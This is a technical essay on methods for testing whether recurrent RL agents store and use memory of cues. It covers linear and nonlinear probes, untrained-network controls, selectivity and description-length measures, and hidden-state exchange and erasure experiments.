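A network without the property can hold a cue indefinitely. One of Jaeger's examples is a single unit that updates its value h to tanh(2h + o). When the input o is zero, the unit settles near +0.96 or −0.96. A cue of +1 or −1 would push it towards one of these values, and a blank corridor would leave it there. If the corridor supplied a constant input of 3, the unit would end up close to +1 after either cue. The same untrained weights can therefore preserve or lose a cue, depending on the inputs that follow.

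### A fading trace, with and without noise

Consider one unit that keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step. The cue adds +1 or −1 to it. Every other observation adds a random amount, unrelated to the cue, with a standard deviation of 0.1. These amounts fade too, so the noise in the unit settles at a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²), or 0.23. The best way to guess the cue is to check whether the unit is above or below zero. After k steps, this guess is right with probability

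Φ(0.9^k / 0.23)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Steps since the cue | Remaining trace | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 94% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 70% | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 57% | 0.60 |

Without noise, the trace shrinks to 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, after 100 steps, but the guess is still right every time because nothing else changes the unit's value.

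A corridor with constant views is close to this noise-free case. Each view adds the same amount after either cue, so the two hidden states differ only by the trace. Randomising the corridor's length does not solve the problem. If each view adds 0.05, the unit drifts towards 0.5, from above after a left cue and from below after a right cue. A threshold of 0.5 then identifies the cue in a corridor of any length.

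This probably explains why untrained networks scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on MemoryS13. The cue in that task is a single bit, and Malegaonkar and colleagues note that the squares of the corridor have identical views.

A probe may miss such a small trace, depending on how the researcher fits it. Suppose a researcher fits a ridge probe with a penalty of 10 on 200 training episodes. The probe reads the unit above after 100 noise-free steps, along with a second unit that reflects wall colour and has a standard deviation of 1. By chance, wall colour will correlate slightly with the cue in the training episodes, which typically gives the second unit a weight of about 0.07. The trace contributes only about 0.00000001 to the prediction, so the prediction depends almost entirely on wall colour and the probe performs at chance on new episodes.

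Rescaling the units to equal variance before fitting reverses this result. The trace then contributes about 0.95 to the prediction, far more than the wall colour, and the probe is almost always right. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) rescales hidden states this way before probing an LSTM agent. Rescaling is reasonable when units differ greatly in size, but it also lets the probe detect traces that a policy head could hardly use. The head would need a weight of about 38,000 to turn a trace of 0.000027 into a score difference of 1.

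Researchers can test how fragile a trace is by adding noise to the recorded hidden states before fitting the probe. If the unit has no other noise, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves accuracy at almost 100 per cent after 10 steps, but lowers it to 93 per cent after 40 steps, 57 per cent after 60 and 50 per cent after 100. When comparing a trained network with an untrained one, researchers should scale the noise to each network's usual range of activity. Otherwise, the network with larger activity has an advantage even if the cue doesn't account for a larger share of that activity.

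### Agents with frozen memories

Wang and colleagues showed that a policy can act on memory traces in frozen recurrent units, whose weights are not trained. In their recall task, MemoryChain, every observation after the one-bit cue is zero, so no later input disturbs the trace. GRUs reached 128 steps whether frozen or trained, while linear recurrent units reached 256 steps when frozen and 512 when trained.

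Training therefore doubled the range of the linear units, but this may have required only a small change in their weights. A linear recurrent unit multiplies each entry of its state by a fixed factor at every step. To keep 1 per cent of the cue, that factor must be 0.982 over 256 steps and 0.991 over 512.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on 18 tasks from POPGym, a benchmark for memory in reinforcement learning. Their average returns were:

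| Recurrent unit | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.458 | 0.464 |

The memoryless agent's returns on the same tasks average about −0.01, so the frozen units provided useful memory. But not every task can show a benefit from training them. In one card-guessing game, every agent earned about 0.50, including the memoryless one. In the hardest version of a task that requires repeating the first observation, every agent did badly. The trained and frozen GRUs differed most when balancing a pole with part of its state hidden, where the trained GRU earned 1.00 and the frozen one 0.70. Wang and colleagues also used different learning rates for trained and frozen units, which could account for some of the differences.

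The results were similar on tasks with richer observations or actions. In simulated robot control with either positions or velocities hidden, agents with frozen GRUs earned 92 per cent of the trained agents' return, and agents with frozen linear units earned 95 per cent. On four tasks with image observations, agents with frozen linear units earned an average return of 0.694, compared with 0.624 for those with trained linear units.

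Training changed more than the policy head in these agents. Wang and colleagues froze only the recurrent units, so the layer before them kept learning and could have strengthened the cue as it entered. Training the mixing layers, which follow each recurrent unit, also raised the frozen agents' POPGym returns. The POPGym agents had two recurrent units in sequence, so the first mixing layer determined what the second unit received. Some of the gain may therefore come from storing more useful information, not just from reading it better.

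When a probe scores as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, it gives no evidence that the agent learned to retain the cue. The cue is still present in both networks, and the agent may use it, since the MemoryChain agents succeeded with random recurrent weights. If both networks score close to 100 per cent, training may still have improved the memory in a way the probe cannot detect, for example by making the trace larger and more resistant to noise.

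### Counting towers

Frozen networks failed in a study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2023), *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents*. The agents moved along a virtual track, saw up to 14 towers on each side and earned a reward of 10 for turning towards the side with more towers. Agents with trained GRUs earned 9.98 on average, while those with frozen GRUs earned −14.5. In another task, the agent had to turn left only if it had seen more than five towers on the left. Agents with trained GRUs averaged 9.1 and those with frozen GRUs −31.0. When the agent had to turn left only after exactly five towers on that side, the averages were 9.4 with trained GRUs and −21.2 with frozen ones.

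Fading traces are poorly suited to counting. In a unit that keeps 90 per cent of its value per step, three left towers from 30 steps ago contribute 0.13 in total, while one right tower from five steps ago contributes 0.59. The right side therefore counts for more in the unit's value, although there were more towers on the left. A readout can correct for this only by combining units that fade at different rates, or by using units that hardly fade.

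However, the rewards do not show that a memory problem caused the failure, because the frozen agents did not reach the end of the track, and walking forward does not require a count. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues also found some units in the frozen GRUs whose activity varied with the difference between the two counts, although less than in trained GRUs.

The frozen agents may have had trouble using this information because their policy was a single linear layer, whereas Wang and colleagues trained several nonlinear layers after their frozen units. Fitting a probe for the difference in towers to both the frozen and the trained GRUs, using the same recorded walks, would show how much of the count was available without training.

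### Tasks that need a learned memory

The control is most informative when random weights do badly but a trained agent can still succeed, and distractors can create this difference. In the earlier example with noise, the random unit identifies the cue only 57 per cent of the time after 30 steps. A trained unit that blocks the later inputs and holds the cue unchanged would be right every time. Without the noise, both would score 100 per cent. Distractors should resemble the cue, as other coloured signs along the corridor would, because a random network may represent a very different kind of input in a separate direction. They should also vary independently of the cue.

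Longer delays help for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues show that the more predictably an environment changes, the closer a linear memory's eigenvalues should be to 1 in absolute value. If a cue stays valid for the whole episode, the memory of it should not fade, and random weights are unlikely to provide such a memory. But the delay should not be so long that the trained agent also fails. Plotting each network's performance against delay shows where the two begin to differ.

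Researchers can also choose a variable that the network must compute. For example, a cue might tell the agent which way to turn, with its meaning reversed if the agent has passed an odd number of floor markers. A random linear network may store the cue and every marker, but it can only add up its inputs. If all combinations are equally common, a logistic probe for the correct turn can do no better than give each turn a probability of one half. A random nonlinear network may do somewhat better, so researchers still need the untrained control. A maze's layout also seems hard to recover from a network with random weights, since a probe on an untrained model barely beat a constant guess in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022).

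A recurrent network with random weights can easily track elapsed time without having learned to. If a unit starts at zero, keeps 90 per cent of its value and receives an input of 0.1 at every step, it holds 1 − 0.9^t after t steps, which increases with t.

In Reveron-Fonseca's study, an LSTM agent found a red ball 25 percentage points more often than a smaller memoryless agent. A memoryless agent of the LSTM's size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM's success rate when it also received the time step. A linear probe could read the time from the trained LSTM's state but not from the current observation. Reveron-Fonseca's method compares that probe score with the score from the same network at its initial weights, which tests whether training made the time easier to read from the LSTM's state.

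### Matching the untrained network

Comparing a trained network with its own initial weights is the most direct control, because it isolates what changed during training. *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026) reran the original initialisation procedure, because the initial weights had not been saved, and replayed the saved inputs. With training, a statistic based on how the networks responded to altered inputs rose from 0.27 to 0.95 in GRUs but fell from 0.66 to 0.55 in simple recurrent networks. A control result from one type of network is therefore a poor guide to results in another.

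The trained and untrained networks should process the same observations. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so on its own it might never walk down the corridor, or it might look at the cue more often than the trained agent does. To prevent this, the researcher can replay the trained agent's recorded observations and previous actions through the untrained network. The researcher should tune the probe's penalty separately for each network, because their hidden states may differ in magnitude.

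Many agents process each observation with an encoder before it reaches the recurrent unit. Training may teach the encoder to make the cue stand out without improving the recurrent unit's ability to retain it. Combining the trained encoder with random recurrent weights can separate these effects. If the probe scores as well on this hybrid as on the fully trained network, it gives no evidence that training the recurrent weights improved retention.

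Memory also depends on the size of the recurrent weights. With the same noise as before, a probe can identify the cue after 20 steps 87 per cent of the time from a unit that keeps 95 per cent of its value at each step, but only 70 per cent of the time from one that keeps 90 per cent. To control for this in a simple recurrent network, a researcher can multiply the initial random recurrent weights by a constant so that their largest eigenvalue matches that of the trained weights. If probe accuracy is higher for the trained network than for the initial one, but no higher than for the rescaled one, training may have extended the memory only by changing the overall scale of the weights.

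For an LSTM, the initial setting of the forget gate can matter more. If the gate starts near 0.5, an entry of the cell state keeps about 0.1 per cent of its value after ten steps. A common alternative is to add a bias of 1, which starts the gate near 0.73 and raises that figure to about 4 per cent.

Random networks with the same overall weight scale can still differ in memory. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) fed random numbers to untrained networks and tried to decode the first number from their activity at step 100. Networks whose units formed a chain did better than networks with random orthogonal weights of the same overall scale, including when noise was added to every unit at every step. The control should therefore keep the trained network's original pattern of connections, and researchers should repeat it with several random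 initialisations to measure how much the score varies by chance.

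## What a weak or failed probe shows

A linear probe's failure to recover a cue from the hidden state does not show that the agent has forgotten it. If the agent reliably turns the correct way in a T-maze, it has remembered the cue, whatever the probe's score. Belinkov quotes language researchers who took low accuracy as evidence that a network did not encode a property, although one group allowed that the network might encode it in a way that was not useful.

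Some probes fail because they were trained on too few episodes or with too large a regularization penalty. Even a well-fitted linear probe can miss a memory if the network stores the cue in a nonlinear code, or in a form that depends on another variable such as the agent's position. If the code changes between conditions, a probe trained in one condition may fail in another. The network may also keep only the part of the history that matters for its actions, while the researcher tries to decode a different part.

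### Several cues in one number

Suppose an agent sees three cues in a row and must later make three turns in the same order. If left is +1 and right is −1, the network could store all three cues in a single number:

s = c_1 + 0.4 c_2 + 0.16 c_3

The last two terms add up to at most 0.56, so the sign of s gives the first turn. At the next step, the network receives its own previous action a, which is +1 or −1, and computes

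new s = 2.5 × (s − a) = c_2 + 0.4 c_3

The sign now gives the second turn, and repeating the step gives the third. The agent makes no mistakes, and its policy head only has to check a sign.

Before the first turn, however, a linear probe fails to identify the second cue. That cue is left when s is 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 or −0.76, and right when s is 0.76, 0.44, −1.24 or −1.56. If all eight combinations are equally common, a logistic regression has its threshold at zero and is correct half the time. After the first turn, a newly fitted probe identifies the second cue every time.

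Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in GRUs that they had trained to repeat up to nine random symbols. The small networks stored each symbol at a magnitude that depended on its place in the sequence. A network with 64 units repeated 97 per cent of the sequences exactly, but most probes could not read the sequence from its hidden state:

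| Probe | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 99% |
| Ordinary nonlinear network | 4% | 100% |
| Probe built for this code | 97% | 100% |

The last probe reads the symbol with the largest magnitude, subtracts it at the right scale, and repeats. On the small network, the ordinary nonlinear probe did almost as badly as the linear one, so a failure of both would not have shown that the information was gone.

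This code may be uncommon in reinforcement-learning agents, because they often have several hundred units and little to remember. Csordás and colleagues found that larger networks stored the symbols in separate directions, where a linear probe could read them. Most of the 64-unit networks also did this when they did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, and the linear probe's accuracy without this feedback was 89 per cent. However, many agents receive their previous action, which provides the feedback this code needs.

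### The maze layout in Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) made an early case for stronger probes of memory and introduced a set of tasks called Memory Maze. An agent walks through a random maze, sees it only in first person and must keep finding objects of a requested colour. For the probing experiments, the researchers trained recurrent networks on recorded walks, then trained probes to predict which squares of the maze contained walls. The probes received the agent's true position and direction along with the hidden state, because the layout used fixed grid coordinates that the first-person views did not reveal.

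Linear probes did poorly on this task. Accuracy rose as the researchers added layers to the probe, up to four hidden layers, and further layers helped little. They therefore used four layers throughout, and scored the probes on the second half of each walk, when the network had had time to explore:

| Input to the probe | 9 by 9 maze | 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant prediction) | 80.8% | 78.3% |
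| Current image | 84.1% | 78.7% |
| Best recurrent network | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Network trained to output the layout | 99.7% | 88.5% |

A constant prediction scores 80.8 per cent in the smaller maze because many squares are the same in most mazes. On an untrained network, the four-layer probe barely beat that baseline, so it could not recover the layout from an arbitrary trace of past images. The probe's score of 94.0 per cent on the trained network is therefore good evidence that the network retained much of the layout.

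A small example shows why a linear probe struggles here. Squares A and B each contain a wall (+1) or not (−1), independently and equally often. The network stores them relative to the agent, as the nearer square n and the farther square f. The agent is equally often at A, where p = +1, and at B, where p = −1. Then

A = ½(n + f) + ½ p (n − f)

The second term multiplies the position by the stored values, but a linear probe can only add its inputs. Its best prediction is ½(n + f), which ignores the position. This is right when the two squares are alike and right half the time when they differ, so the probe's accuracy is 75 per cent. With nine squares in a ring, accuracy falls to 64 per cent. The network has lost no information in either case, and storing whether there is a wall beside the agent may be more useful for choosing the next step.

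If the hidden state stores wall positions relative to the agent, a single linear probe may fail to recover their grid coordinates, because the conversion depends on where the agent is. Fitting a separate linear probe for each agent position would solve this problem, given enough data, as would training the probe to predict wall positions relative to the agent. A four-layer probe can convert the coordinates itself, so its success shows that the hidden state contains the layout, but not that the network forms a map in grid coordinates.

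In the 15 by 15 maze, even the four-layer probe did little better than the constant prediction. Some evidence suggests that this reflected a real lack of memory. A network trained to output the layout reached 88.5 per cent, so a better score was possible. An agent built on the best of the recurrent networks also found only 5.6 objects per episode in mazes of this size, compared with 87.7 for an agent that received the full layout. Adding an objective that trained the network to hold the objects' locations raised the number to 14.7. If the agent had already remembered the locations in a form the probe missed, we would expect a smaller gain, although the extra objective could also have made stored locations easier to use.

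The way an agent encodes information can also change between conditions, as when a probe fitted in short corridors fails in long ones but a newly fitted probe succeeds. In their drone study, Conrad and colleagues use corrected and within-arm gaps to try to distinguish such a change from a loss of information. Even so, they warn that a lower score after an interruption does not prove that the information is permanently lost, and they recommend adding nonlinear probes.

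### Probabilities and log-odds

A probe for the belief can fail because the researcher expressed the belief on the wrong scale. Suppose treasure lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the agent can take noisy peeks that are each right 80 per cent of the time. Every peek that indicates left multiplies the odds of left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and so adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the log-odds:

| Peeks, all indicating left | Belief in left | Log-odds |
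|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.773 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.159 |

A single unit that adds 1 for each left peek and subtracts 1 for each right peek holds everything the agent needs. The log-odds are 1.386 times its value, so a linear probe for them has an R-squared of 1.00. The probability levels off towards 1 while the count keeps rising, so no straight line fits it. When scored after each of the first 20 peeks, the best linear fit to the probability has an R-squared of 0.78. It gives 0.55 when left leads by one peek, where the true probability is 0.80, and more than 1 when left leads by ten.

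If an agent stores its belief as log-odds, a researcher who probes only for the probability might wrongly conclude that the agent tracks its uncertainty badly. Probing only for log-odds could lead to the same mistake with a network that stores the probability itself. Both targets are therefore worth trying, with a limit on the log-odds because they become infinite when the belief reaches 0 or 1.

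The linear memory that Zhao and colleagues constructed in 2026 generalises this counter. Let w be the vector of belief logits, which a softmax turns into the belief. Up to a constant that the softmax removes, the exact update is

w_k = log(T exp(w_(k−1))) + log L_k

Here T contains the probabilities of moving between states, and L_k lists the probability of the newest observation in each state. If each state leads to one next state with certainty, and no two states lead to the same one, T only reorders the entries of w. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, leaving w_k = T w_(k−1) + log L_k, which is linear in the old memory. In the treasure example the state never changes, so T leaves each entry where it is.

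The theorem requires a finite number of states, deterministic transitions between them and one memory entry per state. The recurrence is linear, but a nonlinear encoder must turn each observation into log L_k. If different states can lead to the same next state, the encoder also needs the time step and may need several recent observations. If the agent's actions affect the transitions, the theorem also requires that no action takes two different states to the same next state.

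The exact result no longer holds if the treasure can move at random. If it has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides between peeks, a belief of 0.80 falls to 0.74, which cuts the log-odds by about a quarter, from 1.386 to 1.046. A belief of 0.985 falls to 0.888, which cuts the log-odds by about half, from 4.159 to 2.067, so no fixed rate of decay produces both losses. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear memory with gradual forgetting can still identify the current state, with an error rate that approaches zero as the changes become rarer. But such a memory holds a count that gives less weight to older observations, so a linear probe for the exact log-odds may fit it imperfectly.

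A robot study gives some practical support for linear memory when hidden changes are predictable. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a policy defended an air-hockey goal while losing sight of the puck at times. After 400 milliseconds without seeing the puck, it saved slightly more shots with a fully linear memory than with a 64-unit GRU. The researchers expect nonlinear recurrence to matter when an object can change its behaviour while hidden, for example by hitting something.

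### Remembering only what the action needs

A probe can also test for more detail than the agent needs to remember. Suppose four cues are equally common, with red and blue meaning left and green and yellow meaning right. An agent that stores only the required turn will never make a mistake. A probe for the turn would always be right, but a probe for the colour would be only 50 per cent accurate because two colours share each turn. Since chance is 25 per cent, this could look like a partly lost memory of the colour.

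Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, develop a similar idea for continuous control, where an action might be a motor's force. They argue that the hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief that the optimal action depends on. In their account this is the co-state, a vector with one entry for each state variable. Each entry measures how much the lowest achievable future cost would change if that variable changed slightly. A variable that never affects the cost has an entry of zero, so an agent could act optimally even if a probe for that variable failed.

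With partial observations, Leeftink and colleagues' result is exact when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. The hidden state can then be h = P x̂, where x̂ is the best estimate of the state and P is a fixed matrix that depends on the dynamics and the costs. A linear probe can recover the whole estimate if P is invertible, but if P sends some direction to zero, h lacks the estimate along that direction. For nonlinear systems, they offer an approximation around each trajectory.

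To test whether agents learn such a memory, the researchers had them stabilise a simple model of a nerve cell while observing only its voltage. They calculated the optimal co-states numerically and fitted ridge probes to the hidden states of six types of recurrent network. Since the co-state depends on the state, they also fitted a linear model from the true state to the co-state. Its R-squared was 0.870, roughly what a probe would score on a memory that tracked the state perfectly and stored nothing else.

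When the networks were trained on reward alone, their scores ranged from 0.727 for the LSTM to 0.909 for S6, and only S6 was clearly above the level that state tracking could explain. The probes decoded the state better than the co-state in all six network types. With an added training objective that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the co-state, five of the six rose above the state-tracking level. The theory describes a memory that would be enough for good control, but agents trained only on reward seldom developed it in a linearly readable form. The LSTM's score may be low because the linear probe missed a nonlinear code.

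### Probes that compute the answer

These examples seem to support using stronger probes. Belinkov describes a proposal to use the most complex probe available, on the grounds that it best estimates how much information the network holds. The usual objection is that a complex probe may compute the answer itself.

A probe can compute a variable that the agent never computes, though how serious this problem is depends on the variable. If neither the hidden state nor the probe's other inputs carry a trace of the cue, no probe can predict it in new episodes. But in a maze where an odd number of floor markers reverses the cue, a network might store the cue and the number of markers separately. A nonlinear probe could combine them and output the correct turn, even if the agent always followed the original cue.

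Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a language network. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can then succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

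| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly went into memorising.

Selectivity can also reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks that accuracy barely shows. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained network and 96.6 per cent accurate on the second layer of the trained one, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. They conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

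To apply a control task to an agent, a researcher needs items that recur across episodes as words recur across sentences. If 40 different pictures serve as cues for left or right, the researcher can assign each picture a random side and keep that assignment in both training and test episodes. This does not work in the standard T-maze, which has only two cues, because a random assignment either reproduces the real labels, swaps them or gives both cues the same label. Whole maze layouts that each appear in only one episode do not work either, because they do not recur.

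A shuffled-label control tests for leaks. Shuffling means that a picture's label in training doesn't predict its label in testing, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance. In a control task, by contrast, each picture keeps the same label in training and testing, so a powerful probe should do well.

Researchers sometimes call one control by the other's name. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports selectivity for probes on sequence models, but its control swaps whole label sequences between examples. The control scores stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5. These scores are evidence against a leak, but they do not measure how much the probe could have memorised.

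Low selectivity can come from the hidden state as well as from an overly powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. If a hidden state has a separate direction for each of the 40 pictures, a linear probe can learn any assignment of sides. It then scores 100 per cent on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero even though the hidden state stores every cue.

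### Counting the effort of decoding

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) combine a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. They then count how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In their simpler version, the sender transmits a first block of labels using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. Both sides refit the probe after every block. If the hidden state encodes the labels clearly, the probe predicts well from few examples, which keeps the total number of bits low. On the first layer of a language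 network, a nonlinear probe was 97.5 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 91.9 per cent accurate on the control task, but the labels took 96,000 bits for parts of speech and 515,000 for the control task.

For an agent, each block should consist of whole episodes, with one hidden state taken from each, for example at the junction. Suppose there are 160 episodes with two equally common cues, and the researcher refits the probe after 10, 20, 40 and 80 episodes. Sending the labels without a probe would take 160 bits. With probes trained on one network, the labels in successive blocks take 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per episode, or 41 bits in total. On another network, they take 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 bits per episode, or 86 in total. The final probes are similar, but the cue is much harder to find in the second network.

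The code lengths for the separate blocks also help to explain a weak score. On the second network, a researcher with only 20 episodes would have found almost nothing, yet the code length was still falling in the last block. This suggests that the probe needs more data, whereas a code length that stays near 1 bit suggests that the probe cannot decode the cue or that the cue is absent.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the choice of probe part of the definition of information. For a family V of allowed probes, the usable information about a cue c is

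I_V(h → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | h)

H_V(c) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a probe in V can reach without the hidden state, and H_V(c | h) is the lowest average loss with the hidden state. An encrypted message contains information about its contents, but a reader without the key can use little of it. If V includes every possible probe, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

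Researchers can estimate usable information from held-out losses, as they do when measuring what the hidden state adds to the current observation. In the example of three cues in one number, a linear probe can use only about 0.1 bits of information about the second cue before the first turn and 1 bit afterwards, although the total is 1 bit at both times. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make existing information more usable without creating any. A delay curve can therefore rise after the cue has disappeared, even if the agent has learned nothing new about the cue.

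The right type of probe depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the hidden state retains a cue at all, a researcher can use powerful probes, as long as the observation-only and untrained-network controls use equally powerful ones. To test whether the policy head could read the cue directly, the researcher should use a probe with the same form as the head. If an agent always turns correctly at the T-maze's junction but such a probe fails there, the problem must lie in the probe's data, its fitting or the recorded states.

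## Testing whether the policy uses the stored information

A better probe improves our estimate of what the hidden state contains, but it cannot show whether the policy acts on it. To test that, researchers change the hidden state and observe what the agent does next. In the T-maze, they can exchange the states of two episodes with different cues, erase the cue from the state, or steer the state towards the other cue. For an agent that normally turns the correct way, the predictions are:

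| Intervention | If the agent uses the edited information | If it does not | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | It turns as the donor episode's cue dictates | It turns as its own cue dictates | A state from another episode with the same cue |
| Erasure | It turns correctly half the time | It still turns correctly | An equally large change in a random direction |
| Steering | It turns to the side the researcher chose | It turns as its own cue dictates | An equally large push in a random direction |

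Erasure and steering can test whether a successful agent uses the trace of the cue that the probe found or some other copy.

### Exchanging whole hidden states

To exchange states, a researcher runs two episodes that differ only in the cue. At some step after the cue has disappeared, the researcher copies the hidden state, and the cell state if the agent uses an LSTM, from the left-cue episode into the right-cue episode. The right-cue episode then continues, and the researcher counts how often the agent turns left.

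When the two episodes are perfectly matched, we can predict the result without running the experiment. The edited agent has the donor's hidden state and will receive the same observations, so it must turn left as often as the donor would have. The exchange then confirms only that the researcher copied all the state the agent carries from one time step to the next.

Exchanging recurrent states between episodes is more informative when the agent could also infer the cue from its surroundings. For example, an agent may drift towards the cued side as it walks. After the exchange, it could be beside the right wall with a state from a left-cue episode. If it turns left, the stored information influenced its choice more than the view of the wall did, and a right turn indicates the opposite.

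Exchanging states between episodes replaces the whole state, so it cannot show which part affected the agent's behavior. If the episodes are not matched for position and elapsed time, the agent also receives the other episode's estimates of both, as may have happened in the transplants between drone flights. Exchanging states between two episodes with the same cue measures how much these mismatched estimates disturb the agent.

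The robot policies in *T4CT* show how much an exchange can add to a probe. They learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but they update a fixed-size memory as they act. The study compared a policy trained in a standard way with one trained by a new method, on a task where the robot had to reach for the cube of the cued colour among five cubes. Probes could decode the cue almost perfectly from both policies' memories.

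The researchers took 78 recorded moments of choice and replaced the memory at each with memories from four other episodes, one for each of the other colours. They kept the observation the same, along with the random noise from which the policy generates its action. In a separate comparison, they changed the noise and kept the memory:

| | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the cued colour with its own memory | 39% | 96% |
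| Reaches for the new colour after the exchange | 16% | 95% |
| Changes its choice when the memory changes | 11% | 99% |
| Changes its choice when the noise changes | 56% | 1% |

The standard policy's 16 per cent is about what we would expect if it ignored its memory. If it reached for the original colour 39 per cent of the time whatever its memory held, it would reach for each of the other four colours about 15 per cent of the time. The result was still 16 per cent when the researchers kept only memories from which the probe recovered the cue with at least 95 per cent confidence, so unclear memories do not explain it.

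The policy probably fails to use its memory because of how it is trained. Standard training teaches the policy to remove noise from a demonstrated action. Even when the action and noise are mixed equally, the noisy action reveals the chosen cube 81 per cent of the time, so the policy can learn to do well without its memory. The new method also trains a decoder to predict the action from only the memory and the current observation, and the policy then refines that prediction. Further standard training with twenty times more weight on the moment of choice did not help, as the policy followed the exchanged memory in 21 to 22 per cent of cases, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

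In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) exchanged memories in reinforcement-learning agents. Their agent is a Transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer. When the buffer fills, the agent compresses the old summary and the buffered steps into a new summary of four vectors, then empties the buffer. At that point, the summary is the only record of earlier events, so it serves as a recurrent hidden state.

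In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, which stay in the same places. The researchers replaced the agent's summary with one from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to the spot matching the key's location in the other room far more often than it did with its own summary. As a second control, the researchers replaced the summary with the blank one that starts every task. This also removed the agent's correct memory, but the agent went first to that spot much less often, so the content of the other room's summary must have directed the search.

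In another task, the agent watches a stream of cards and reports how many of a given category it has seen. After an exchange of summaries, it reported the counts that the donor's summary implied. Linear probes could decode these counts from the summary almost perfectly, and could also decode the key's position well. The probes and exchanges together are good evidence that the agents used this kind of information, but exchanging the whole summary does not show that they read it along the probe's direction.

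Researchers can also locate a memory by swapping one part of the state at a time. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) did this in a recurrent sequence model that was not a reinforcement-learning agent. The model received a cue naming one key, then many key-value pairs, then a question. Copying only the first layer's state from just after the cue into a run without a cue restored the cue's benefit. Copying the states of layers two to four did not, and neither did copying a first-layer state from a run whose cue named a different key.

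### Swapping only the probe's direction

To test the trace that a probe found, the researcher must change the state along the probe's weight vector w and leave the rest alone. The probe's reading is w·h, and the following edit changes that reading to any chosen value t:

h′ = h + w (t − w·h)/(w·w)

The edit changes the hidden state only along w. For a swap, t is the reading from the donor's hidden state, w·h_donor. If the agent uses the direction w to choose its turn, it should follow the donor's cue, provided the readings differ enough to affect the choice.

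A useful comparison is the opposite swap, in which the researcher copies the donor's whole state but keeps the original value along w. In the two-unit agent from earlier, unit one stores a large copy of the cue that the policy head never reads, and unit two stores a small copy that it does read. If the probe uses only unit one, swapping the value along w doesn't change the agent's turn, but swapping everything else makes the agent turn as the donor would.

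In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar pair of edits to a larger set of directions. Their GRU agents solved the same maze repeatedly and kept their hidden state between episodes. An agent typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route from a blank state, but about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state saved after it had settled.

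They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in which the hidden states and the agents' routes were most strongly correlated. When they kept only these directions and replaced the rest with random values, the agent still took only about 50 steps. When they randomised these directions and kept the rest, the agent again took about 250 steps.

The first of these edits also serves as a control for the second. It shows that an agent can tolerate random values in much of its hidden state, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the loss after the second edit. The experiment is good evidence that the agent uses stored information about its route. However, it does not show that the agent uses a particular past observation, because the selected directions contain everything that varies with the route.

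### Erasing the cue

For erasure, the researcher sets the reading to the same value in every episode. If we subtract the average hidden state beforehand, that value is zero and the edit becomes

h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w)

In the T-maze, the probe's reading is then the same after both cues. If the agent relied on what the probe reads, it will either guess or always turn the same way, and either way it will succeed half the time. It should still walk to the junction as usual, and if it stops in the corridor, it has lost more than its memory of the cue.

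Language researchers call this approach amnesic probing. As Belinkov describes it, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's internal states and measured how much worse the model became at its original task. Removing a property that a probe could read accurately did not always cause a large drop in performance.

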